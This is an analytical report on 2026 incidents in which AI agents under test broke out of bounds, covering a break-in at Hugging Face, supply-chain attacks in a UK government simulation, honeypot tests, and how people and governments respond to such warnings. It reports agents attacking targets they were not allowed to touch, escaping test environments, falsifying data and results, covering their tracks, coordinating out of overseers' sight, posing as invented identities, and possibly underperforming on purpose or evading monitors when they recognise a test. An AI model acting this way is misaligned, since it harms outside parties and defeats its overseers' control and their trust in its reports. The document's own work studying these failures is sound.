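Closer scrutiny explains the timing of the disclosures well. Anthropic found its three incidents within about a day of starting its review, and the oldest were already three months old. The wiki messages and the police tip also date from before August but came out in the autumn. So the rush of disclosures isn't evidence that agents were getting worse. But scrutiny doesn't explain why the incidents happened, and AISI caught its case through ordinary security monitoring.

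Shared test design explains more of the incidents than the shared contractor does. In most cases where an account of the task has been published, the agent was stuck. Opus 4.7 and Anthropic's research model couldn't reach their simulated targets, some of the UK agents had a prompt that seemed to rule out any permitted solution, OpenAI's agents couldn't get the health statistics they needed, and many of the tasks behind the Hugging Face attack were impossible. The agents also had some route to the internet in each case. Routinely giving agents blocked tasks and a route to the internet would be a systemic cause, even if the models had no tendency in common.

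Mythos 5 is the best evidence that test design can't be the whole explanation. In two environments run by different organisations, it tried to get malicious code onto the computers of people who had nothing to do with the exercise. In one, the prompt said there was no internet. In the other, the UK case, the testers had provided it. A false belief about the internet therefore can't explain the UK case, and neither can open access alone, because other models with the same access mostly stayed within bounds. The two cases shared the model and a hacking task with the usual filters off. This suggests that Mythos 5 itself tends to go out of bounds when a task is hard.

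It is less clear whether similar training gives models from different companies the same tendency. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded its July research model for cheating, but there is no comparable public finding for Anthropic's or Meta's models. The UK results are also some evidence against a uniform tendency, since Mythos 5 went out of bounds far more often than Sol. The five other models had no bad runs in a combined 44, but their true rate could still be as high as about 7%.

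After the first two companies' disclosures, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote that two in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern". That was right at the time, but the later cases make it hard to deny a pattern of poor containment at OpenAI, Anthropic and the outside testers they rely on. They also make it likely that the models share a tendency, but they don't show how strong it is or whether training methods cause it.

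### A judgement from before July

METR published its first Frontier Risk Report in May 2026, so it was written without hindsight about the summer. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and private information about how the companies used them. METR concluded that agents working inside these companies "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a small rogue deployment, meaning a group of agents running on their own without people knowing.

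The report also documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Some agents escaped their test environments, faked results or tried to cover their tracks. Nobody knew about the fault at Irregular until July, so neither the fault nor the extra scrutiny that followed can account for these cases. They are probably the best evidence that the behaviour was already widespread. However, without a denominator, the count doesn't give a rate, and METR was looking for misbehaviour when it collected the cases.

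The report's prediction was reasonably accurate. In July, hundreds of agents organised themselves for days without OpenAI's leaders knowing. But METR had been writing about agents in everyday use inside a company, and these agents were being tested. METR also wrote only "plausibly", so a summer without incidents wouldn't have refuted the prediction. The attack still surprised Cotra, who works at METR.

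METR now wants companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers lead, or at least thoroughly review, the investigation of the worst ones. The Decoder reports that those researchers would be able to run the models and analyse the training data to find out whether particular reinforcement learning caused the behaviour. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* also raises the question of whether training might hide evidence of worse misalignment. This makes incident counts hard to interpret, because a developer that trains the behaviour away after each incident could record fewer incidents without making its model safer.

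## Controlled tests of the models after the incident

Controlled tests are the most direct way to check whether OpenAI fixed the behaviour behind the July break-in, because researchers can put a newer model and an older one in the same situation and compare what they do. Two results from September 2026 seem to conflict. In OpenAI's own test, its new model Astra never went after a forbidden target, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so more than half the time. But in a simulation by the UK's AISI, Astra attacked outsiders more than four times as often as Sol.

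### OpenAI's honeypot test

A honeypot test offers a model a forbidden shortcut in a simulated setting and records whether the model takes it. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, describes one that OpenAI built from ExploitGym, the hacking test behind the July break-in. OpenAI chose the hardest ExploitGym tasks and planted an additional prize in the infrastructure around each one. Reaching that prize took about as much hacking as some of the easier ExploitGym tasks. OpenAI wanted to know whether a model would leave the infrastructure alone, no matter how often it failed at the assigned task.

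With both models on their highest reasoning setting and the usual hacking safeguards off, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, and it solved 1.3% of the tasks legitimately. OpenAI had reported Sol's rate as 56% two days earlier, and *GPT-6 Astra*, its launch announcement, gives 48%. The figures may come from different settings or versions of the test, but the discrepancy has little effect on the comparison because Astra's rate was zero.

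A zero still leaves room for a small risk. If a model attacks with probability p in each run, the chance of seeing no attacks in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives a rough upper limit on the true rate:

p < 3 / n

OpenAI reports the result as a percentage and doesn't give the number of runs. But it also says that Astra arguably tried to contact other agents in 0.2% of runs of this test. That implies at least 400 runs, because one run out of fewer would round to more than 0.2%. With 400 runs, the upper limit is about 0.75%. Those runs may have covered several reasoning settings, so there could be fewer at the highest setting, and with 100 runs the limit would be 3%. Runs on the same task also tend to have similar outcomes, which raises the limit further.

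The gap between the models is very unlikely to be due to luck. If Astra attacked as often as Sol, the chance of no attacks in just ten runs would be about 1 in 3,000. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in July, and an attack rate of 0.75% would mean 75 attackers in every 10,000 agents.

OpenAI says it developed the test after the incident and did not build training environments to target it. It had penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other training tasks, so the result is some evidence that this training generalised to a situation Astra hadn't seen. OpenAI also notes that the test involved only two planted services during unusually hard hacking tasks, which limits what it can show about other situations.

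### The British simulation

AISI based its test on recent cases in which agents had carried out supply-chain attacks on real open-source projects, as one did during AISI's own exercise in July. Such attacks slip malicious code into software that other people will install. AISI gave each model a difficult hacking exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Other AI models simulated the internet and everyone on it, so the agents couldn't harm anyone.

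Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that, with OpenAI's filters for hacking requests switched off, a pre-release version of Astra completed an unrequested attack on an out-of-scope target in 29.2% of runs. Sol did so in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 never did. Astra also invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

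OpenAI's system card included an earlier, much lower count from AISI: 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. AISI was still running follow-up experiments then, so a change in the set-up may explain the difference. In those 499 runs, AISI didn't specify whether the internet was off limits. When it ruled the internet out more explicitly, Astra attacked in only 2 of 500 runs. In most of the attacks, then, nobody had clearly told Astra to stay off the internet, so the words "despite being told not to" in Help Net Security's headline describe only a few of them.

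Clear instructions seem to be an easy and effective safeguard, but they don't prevent every attack. A rate of two attacks in 500 runs would still mean about 40 in 10,000. In July, OpenAI told its agents to use only the specified software flaw, and many of them attacked Hugging Face anyway.

### Why Astra passed one test and not the other

| | OpenAI's honeypot test | AISI's simulation |
|---|---|---|
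| Incident behind the test | The Hugging Face break-in | Attacks on open-source projects |
| Forbidden target | Two services planted near the task | Outside projects on a simulated internet |
| What counted | A substantial attack | A completed attack |
| Sol | 55.4% | 6.3% |
| Astra | 0% | 29.2% |

Part of the answer may be skill. A model completes an attack only if it tries and then succeeds:

P(completed attack) = P(tries) × P(succeeds | tries)

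Suppose each model tried to attack in 35% of its AISI runs. If Sol succeeded in 18% of its attempts and Astra in 83%, we'd get almost exactly the published results, even though the models were equally inclined to attack.

Astra is better at hacking than Sol. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that Astra took over a well-defended simulated company network in every run it completed, while Sol failed every time. AISI had disabled Astra's safeguards, and no people were defending the network. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the contractor Irregular, also reports a sharp increase in ability, but no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

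But skill probably isn't the whole explanation. AISI found that Astra carried out a range of unsanctioned attack activities more often than the older models, and some of these, such as posting from a fake account, take little skill. A lack of skill also can't explain Astra's result of zero in the honeypot test, because the planted target was easier to reach than the real one.

In many runs of AISI's simulation, Astra sought permission before it attacked. A canned message then left the decision up to the model. Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. So Astra seems to check for authorisation more than its predecessors did, but to accept very weak evidence of it.

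This would explain why a clear ban made such a difference. It also fits OpenAI's finding that models doing coding work tend to assume an action is allowed unless someone has unambiguously prohibited it. It fits the honeypot test less well, since the restriction on the planted target was also unspoken. Perhaps a service right next to the task looks more obviously off limits than the open internet does, or more like a trap.

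The honeypot test is better evidence on whether OpenAI fixed the July behaviour, but AISI's simulation is more relevant to systemic risk. A government body designed it, and the behaviour it tests for is best known from an Anthropic model, Mythos 5, in the UK exercise. When an OpenAI model does the same thing under similar conditions, the behaviour is harder to treat as one company's mistake. In its summary, AISI compares Astra only with "previous OpenAI models", and the evidence would be much stronger if it ran the same simulation on several companies' newest models.

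In July, AISI found that every model it checked tried to cheat on its hacking tests at least some of the time, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). AISI defines cheating as any out-of-scope or prohibited action taken to achieve the task's goal. Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of tests.

Sol therefore has at least three published rates of going out of bounds: 6.3%, 12.6% and 55.4%. They vary because the tasks, temptations and definitions differ. Anyone adding a propensity threshold to a safety framework would have to decide which situation to measure, and a company could pass or fail the same model by choosing a different one.

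### The model that OpenAI held back

The tests of GPT-6.1 Astra, whose release OpenAI shelved in late September, seem to have measured propensity of this kind. The model fell short in staying within its scope and authorisation and in accurately reporting to the user what it had done. The public knows little else about the tests.

In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford said OpenAI hadn't publicly defined the first of these. Andrea Baronchelli, a professor at City St George's, University of London, said the information released didn't show how likely the model was to cause harm.

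It is also hard to know whether GPT-6.1 behaved worse than Astra. OpenAI had updated some of its alignment tests on 22 September, six days before the news came out, so GPT-6.1 may have been given different tests from the ones Astra passed at launch. Astra might have failed too if OpenAI had simply raised its standards. But if GPT-6.1 behaved worse, OpenAI's improvements didn't carry over reliably from one version to the next. OpenAI could settle this by publishing both models' scores on the same tests.

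OpenAI has since released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that it came out about two weeks before AISI published results for it on 1 December. If so, OpenAI went about 75 days without a major release after Astra.

In AISI's December results, GPT-6.2 broke into the same simulated company network that Astra had, in a median of 15.4 hours compared with Astra's 42.6. These results measure what GPT-6.2 can do, but they don't show whether it stays in scope when it has the choice. Barez warned that training a model to do better on the tests where a problem appeared "does not necessarily address the underlying issue", and asked for evidence that any improvement holds elsewhere.

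In its system cards, Anthropic changed its risk rating from "very low" in July 2026 to "low" in September, but its findings on its chemical and biological thresholds did not change. If both ratings describe the same risk on the same scale, Anthropic had become more concerned about something that those thresholds don't measure. But each system card is about a particular model, and a company can raise its rating because it has become less sure of its evidence, without any new sign of danger. The change is therefore a reason to ask what Anthropic saw, but only weak evidence that the danger grew.

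### When a model recognises a test

A model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than it would otherwise. Apollo Research tested Astra for three days before its release and found that Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. At the highest setting, Astra's figure was 50.6%. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment.

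We can add this to the earlier limit. Suppose a model recognises the test in a share r of its runs and always behaves well in those. Only the other runs tell us anything, so the limit becomes

p < 3 / (n × (1 − r))

With 400 runs, the upper limit rises from 0.75% to 1.5% if the model recognises half of them as tests, and to 7.5% if it recognises 90%. If it recognises all of them, a result of zero is no evidence of how it behaves when it thinks the situation is real.

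A LessWrong post, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, applies this objection to the honeypot test. It points out that Astra reasoned about its grading in at least half of those runs and suggests that Astra may have behaved well because it recognised a contrived set-up.

OpenAI's data give this only limited support. Much of Astra's reasoning about grading was about whether the task was impossible on purpose, which isn't the same as noticing the planted target. OpenAI had another AI model read the reasoning, and it attributed the good behaviour to thoughts about oversight in only 3.4% of the runs where Astra behaved well. Sol reasoned about its grading in about 98% of runs and still attacked in most of them.

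The post replies that Astra might recognise the test without writing that down. If mentioning the test and not mentioning it both count as signs of faking, no transcript could clear the model. But OpenAI's findings make the worry more reasonable. Astra can do much more than earlier models without written reasoning, and has more control over the reasoning it does write. When OpenAI told it to evade monitors, it sometimes succeeded. Transformer, an AI news site, quotes OpenAI's admission that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". It also quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as "very worried" that Astra is already doing this on safety tasks.

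A model that recognizes a test can also look worse than it is. If Astra attacked in AISI's simulation only because it correctly recognized that the targets were fake, the 29.2% figure would be much weaker evidence of what it would do to real ones. Astra often considered that the targets might be fake, and sometimes spotted inaccuracies in the simulation. AISI calls this the main limitation of its results. But a model that attacks whenever it believes its targets are fake is still dangerous, because it can be wrong. Mythos 5, for example, decided that it was in a simulation shortly before its code ran on 15 real systems.

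It is difficult to hide a test from a capable agent. In April, AISI reported that an agent in one of its isolated test environments had worked out AISI's name and who a human operator was, despite AISI's initial precautions.

OpenAI tried to make the testing less obvious to the models by replaying 54,218 real coding tasks from its own staff, with Astra or Sol taking the next turn. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in only 9.6% of these. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The improvement was slightly larger when OpenAI left out the cases in which either model showed awareness of a test. This is probably the best evidence that Astra doesn't behave better only because it knows it is being tested, though it covers ordinary office coding and not hacking with the safeguards off. But Astra was flagged more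 often than Sol for searching for credentials, and the July agents first got into Hugging Face through exposed credentials.

### Preparing for the last incident

The same LessWrong post points out that Astra improved most on tests that resemble the July incident. It calls this a "whack-a-mole approach" that would leave the underlying problem unfixed, and argues that the pattern is hard to explain any other way. OpenAI's system card includes enough results to check this.

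| What the model did | Does the test resemble the July incident? | Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked a planted target during a hacking task | Closely | 55.4% | 0% |
| Followed improper instructions on a message board | Closely | 52% | 0% |
| Worked round a warning or access barrier | Partly | 64% | 19% |
| Caused an unwanted outcome in simulated office work | No | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Falsified data in a simulated research task | No | 36% | 0.17% |
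| Misbehaved seriously in replayed coding tasks | No | 0.135% | 0.063% |

The pattern is weaker than the post claims. The clearest exception is the falsified data in Apollo's research task, because the task had nothing to do with hacking and Astra's rate was over 200 times lower than Sol's. The post gives Sol's rate on this task as 0.36%, but OpenAI reports 36 of 100 runs. The improvement in office work was also more than fivefold, though it was less than threefold when both models had the default instructions about when to ask for approval.

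Astra therefore seems better behaved than Sol in a fairly general way. *GPT-6 Astra*, a LessWrong commentary on the system card, reproduces an exchange in which an OpenAI employee known as roon made roughly this claim, while agreeing that low rates of cheating are not the same as alignment. He also expected the company's measurements to "break discontinuously", which is a good reason not to assume the trend will continue in future models.

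Astra scored well on OpenAI's tests but badly on AISI's simulation, which was built from a different kind of incident. A general improvement can therefore leave some failures unfixed. Even AISI's simulation was a response to behaviour that people had already seen, and Help Net Security quotes the institute as calling the detection of new kinds of failure "an urgent and open technical question".

Most of the published tests also involved one agent at a time, unlike the July attack. Baronchelli said his research shows that group size can change how AI agents behave. OpenAI has started to test communication between agents. In its message board test, Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and Astra in 27%. But the messages were written in advance, so no group could form. OpenAI acknowledges that none of its measurements cover communication between agents working for the same user, although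 it had already noticed such communication in internal testing.

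## How people and governments respond to warnings

Under the effect definition, an event counts as a warning shot only if people act differently afterwards. In experiments, a close call often makes people less careful.

### Why a lucky escape can make people careless

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate the manager of a space mission. The manager made the same decisions in every version, but the mission either succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and well above the one whose mission failed. An organisation that judges its managers this way will learn little from a near miss, because it thinks nothing went wrong.

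In *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) asked members of the public and professionals in risk analysis and natural disasters to choose flood insurance. In both groups, people who had been through a near miss chose less cover than people who hadn't, and some chose none. They were also less willing to evacuate before a hurricane. According to Newswise, they perceived less risk even though the researchers had given them information suggesting that the risk was high. If disaster experts make this mistake, AI researchers probably can too.

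How a near miss affects people's decisions depends on how they interpret it. If a tree happens to stop a mudslide from reaching your house, you can conclude that the house is safe, or that you would have died without the tree. Dillon's *Close encounters* calls the first reading a resilient near miss and the second a vulnerable one. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) compared the two readings in decisions about evacuating a household before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season, and drilling for oil in deep water. People who thought of the near miss as a disaster that did not occur made riskier decisions. Thinking of it as a disaster that almost happened counteracted this and encouraged precautions.

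A frightening near miss may do no more than cancel out false reassurance. In an experiment in Dillon and Tinsley's *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (2015), some participants heard about an earlier near miss that did no harm, some about one with obvious bad consequences, and some about neither. The first group was less likely to take precautions than either of the others. Hearing about a harmless near miss had made them more optimistic in general.

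Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. In 1996, many people in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. Dillon notes that when Hurricane Fran approached later that year, the earlier false alarm only slightly influenced whether they left. According to Georgetown University, a study of airline data from 1990 to 2007 by Peter Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley found that airlines improved after accidents and after near misses with obvious danger, but not after near misses that looked harmless.

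Becoming calmer after a close call isn't always a mistake. Suppose you have no idea how often a certain kind of close call turns into a disaster, so you consider every rate from 0% to 100% equally likely. You should then give the first one a 50% chance of ending badly. After n close calls without a disaster, the chance for the next one falls to

1 / (n + 2)

which is about 8% after ten. This reasoning fails if you already know the odds, because then a lucky escape shouldn't change them. It also fails if the system keeps changing. AI developers replace their models every few months, so ten harmless escapes by last year's agents are weak evidence about next year's.

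The July break-in did some damage but was a near miss for anything worse, and people can read it as a sign of either resilience or vulnerability. Hugging Face locked the agents out within days, which makes the defences look resilient. But many of the agents' runs had already ended for unknown reasons. If the attack shrank by chance, vulnerability is the more accurate reading.

### How an organisation gets used to a warning

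In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how a whole organisation can make the same mistake. She studied the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked past the rubber O-rings that were supposed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets.

Engineers first found a damaged O-ring after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. The design didn't allow for any damage, but the shuttle had come back safely. The engineers analysed the problem, concluded that the joint had enough margin, and carried on. When shuttles came back from later flights with more damage, they did the same, and each time they accepted a wider range of damage. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. As Literary Hub summarises it, an organisation comes to treat a departure from its own standards as normal if repeating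 it doesn't cause a catastrophe.

Vaughan found that people had mostly followed the rules, reviewing each problem and documenting why it was acceptable. Her explanation is more uncomfortable than the usual story of reckless managers, because it means a company can follow its safety process faithfully and still get used to a danger.

The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in such cold weather. Their managers overruled them after NASA objected. The discussion of temperature concentrated on flights with damaged O-rings, which had happened in both warm and cool weather. The presidential commission that investigated the accident also counted the flights without damage:

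| Temperature of the joint at launch | Flights | Flights with O-ring damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |

If temperature had made no difference, there would have been only about a 1 in 300 chance that all four cold flights were among the seven damaged ones. The engineers had the evidence they needed, but much of it came from the flights without damage. AI developers have the same reason to count their runs without incidents.

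OpenAI's conduct before the break-in resembles Vaughan's account in some ways. Staff noticed the agents' message boards in May and again in late June, when they let the run continue. Nobody has published what those staff were thinking, so the cause may have been confusion or haste. But Vaughan's theory predicts that an unexplained behaviour will seem less alarming the second time. When a team sees an agent do something its designers had ruled out, the theory suggests that the team should have to explain it before the next run, even if the behaviour caused no damage.

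### Which warnings led to agreements

The political scientist John Kingdon thought that policy changes when three things coincide: people recognise a problem, somebody has a workable solution ready, and the politics are favourable. A disaster by itself supplies only the first of these. This helps explain why some alarming events led quickly to international agreements while others didn't.

| Event | International result | Time taken |
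|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island nuclear accident, 1979 | Voluntary safety reviews, no treaty | – |
| Discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole, 1985 | The Montreal Protocol | Two years |
| Chernobyl nuclear disaster, 1986 | Two binding conventions | Five months |
| SARS outbreak, 2003 | A revision of existing health regulations | Two years |
| Ebola outbreak, 2014 | Calls for better coordination, no treaty | – |
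| Fukushima nuclear accident, 2011 | A non-binding action plan | Months |
| COVID-19 | A pandemic agreement without the United States | About five years |

After Chernobyl, governments agreed to warn one another about nuclear accidents and to help with the response. They could act quickly because the International Atomic Energy Agency already existed, with technical experts, treaty lawyers and the Soviet Union as a member. The radiation had also crossed borders, and everyone knew where it had come from. Three Mile Island released very little radiation and harmed no other country, so governments treated it mainly as an American problem.

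Scientists identified the danger to the ozone layer in 1974, and the United Nations had a negotiating framework in place by 1985, so the shock of the ozone hole does not by itself explain the treaty that followed. The chemical company DuPont, which had opposed regulation, came to support a treaty as it saw a market for substitutes. COVID-19 did far more damage than any other event in the table, but governments argued about its origin, competed for vaccines and took more than three years to negotiate an agreement that nobody can directly enforce.

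These cases suggest that five conditions help governments act on a warning: an institution that can bring them together, a clear cause, harm that crosses borders, compatible political interests and a ready solution. The cause of the July break-in was unusually clear, because the two companies matched the stolen credentials within days and OpenAI admitted responsibility. The break-in meets the other conditions poorly, because no AI body has the IAEA's standing with rival governments, the United States and China are competing, and the damage was small. Better isolation and monitoring are available, but nobody knows how to train a highly capable agent that reliably won't cheat.

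This comparison is only a rough guide. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, so seven famous cases can't show which conditions matter most. Fukushima also doesn't fit well. It had a clear cause and the IAEA was available, but no new treaty followed, possibly because the Chernobyl conventions already covered much of what governments wanted.

A warning can also have its main effect years later. After Three Mile Island, the American nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and compares their performance. After Chernobyl, operators around the world copied the idea. The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 led first to a hotline between Washington and Moscow, and the broader treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons came in 1968.

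### A pause that began before any accident

In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments. Researchers had just learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow it in bacteria. Berg and his colleagues worried that someone might accidentally make a bacterium that resisted antibiotics or carried genes from a tumour virus. Nobody had been hurt, and the signers wanted to do this research themselves.

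The moratorium lasted about seven months. In February 1975, roughly 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to its estimated danger. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside them. Scientists would continue to hold off on the most dangerous ones.

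The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these principles into detailed guidelines in 1976. NIH-funded researchers had to follow them, but compliance was voluntary for private companies. Over the next few years, the NIH relaxed the guidelines as experiments and experience suggested that the danger was smaller than people had feared.

Asilomar is an encouraging precedent for a pause that leads to rules, but frontier developers face a harder problem. In 1974, few laboratories could do the work, one funder had influence over many of them, and there was hardly any industry to lose money. The scientists could also describe the forbidden experiments in a few sentences. OpenAI's pauses covered only its own work, and OpenAI decided when its new safeguards were good enough to resume.

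### How far a warning moves sceptics

Even a serious incident may not bring people with very different views of AI much closer together. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger to discuss it during April and May 2023. The concerned participants were experts in the subject, and the sceptics were mostly forecasters with strong records on other questions. By the end, the median estimate of the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% in the concerned group and 0.12% among the sceptics.

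The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best they found was a judgement by independent evaluators that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers expected that learning whether this had happened would, on average, close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap. Rosenberg (2025), in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, later described the study as exploring the limits of this kind of collaboration.

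According to secondary accounts of the study, severe warning events would raise the sceptics' estimate only from 0.10% to 0.25%. If that is right, the sceptics would still be taking the evidence into account, because their odds would rise by a factor of about 2.5. Evidence of the same strength would raise an estimate of 20% to 38%, an increase of 18 percentage points compared with the sceptics' 0.15. A sceptic can therefore respond reasonably to a warning and still see no need for a new policy.

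The groups were small, and people don't always predict their own reactions well. Surveying the same people with the same question before and after July 2026 would give much better evidence, but there doesn't seem to be a published survey of this kind. Polls that only measure current worry can't show whether the break-in caused it.

Before the outside investigators published their report, one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, described a fictional scenario to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He based it on details of the real incident that he couldn't yet reveal, and toned them down. Patel later admitted that the scenario had seemed outlandish at the time. This is only one conversation, but it comes close to a natural experiment, and it suggests that some sceptics had underestimated what had already happened.

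Grace Liu, Rachit Dubey and colleagues found in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025) that people thought climate change had a greater impact when a chart showed whether a lake had frozen each winter than when it showed gradually rising temperatures. AI capabilities also tend to improve in steps that each look small, so a company's announcement that a model has reached the Critical threshold may alarm the public more than a steady rise in test scores would. A rising tendency to break rules has no such threshold, so people could more easily get used to it.

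### What employees and governments did

*Pacing the Frontier*, a letter signed by employees of frontier AI companies, asks for tools to slow AI development but doesn't specify when to use them. The request addresses the race between companies. It wouldn't fix a badly isolated test or stop training from rewarding cheating, though a company under less pressure might isolate its tests and design its training more carefully.

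Congress focused more on the incident itself. Besides the letter from 30 members and the House subcommittee's request for a briefing, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). These inquiries could address the causes found in July more directly than any other government response. Congressional committees can subpoena records, so they could investigate how training had encouraged the behaviour and what happened inside OpenAI between 13 and 19 July, both of which OpenAI's agreement with the outside investigators excluded.

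The Federal Trade Commission's investigation is a doubtful example of a response to the break-in. Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) that an official had confirmed the investigation on 30 September, but according to Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026), it began before OpenAI disclosed the break-in. The incident can't have prompted the investigation, though it may have given the investigators more to ask about.

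On 29 September, ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) lists its contents as internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. The Associated Press reported separately that Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI, while leading executives were urging caution. The government was therefore resisting a slowdown that some of the companies were asking for.

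Four days earlier, the United States had announced a regular dialogue with China and a channel for discussing AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The channel could stop one government from mistaking a runaway agent for a deliberate attack by the other, but it would not help contain the agent.

| Response | Can it force a company to change? | Does it address the causes found in July? |
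|---|---|---|
| Employee letter | No | Indirectly, by seeking to reduce competitive pressure |
| Congressional inquiries | They can demand evidence, and Congress can legislate | Potentially, including how training rewarded cheating |
| FTC investigation | Possibly | Unclear |
| White House accord | No | Partly: auditors could catch weak isolation, missing monitors and ignored alerts |
| US–China channel | No | No, it helps only after an incident |

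None of these responses is purely about cyber misuse. The one most clearly aimed at misuse was OpenAI's decision to limit access to Astra's advanced hacking features. This may keep criminals from using them, but it wouldn't have affected the July agents, which were running inside OpenAI at the company's request.

No government seems to have responded to the break-in with a binding rule by the end of November. New York's RAISE Act was already law before July. A binding EU change took effect on 27 July, but it postponed duties for high-risk AI systems, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It had been in preparation long before the break-in, so it isn't evidence of how Europe reacted.

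### Was the warning heeded or wasted?

The main evidence that people heeded the warning is that companies accepted pauses, extra monitoring and outside scrutiny. Governments also moved fairly quickly by historical standards, since the accord and the channel with China both came within ten weeks. Three Mile Island's most useful results were new American rules and a voluntary industry body, and it would have been a mistake to conclude after four months that the accident had changed little because no treaty had followed.

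Those who think the warning was wasted can point out that nearly all of this depends on companies' goodwill. Many news organisations covered the outside investigators' findings only briefly. Some commentators saw reason for calm because they thought anyone should have expected this behaviour from agents trained to get high scores, but if current training predictably produces agents that break into other companies, the problem is more likely to recur. Greenblatt expects AI companies to fix the visible faults without fixing their underlying causes, which could teach models to hide their misbehaviour better.

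The pessimists have the stronger case on training. Outside auditors can check whether a test is properly isolated, and companies have a commercial reason to fix embarrassing leaks. But no government response so far requires a company to show that its training doesn't reward cheating, or to publish how often its agents break rules.

The pessimists' case is weaker if they mean that it is too late to act, because the inquiries were recent and the accord could still become the basis for something stronger. The nuclear industry's voluntary inspections worked partly because a regulator could punish a plant that ignored its problems. The accord's auditors have no regulator to back them, so they will depend on the companies to show them the training records and let them report what they find.
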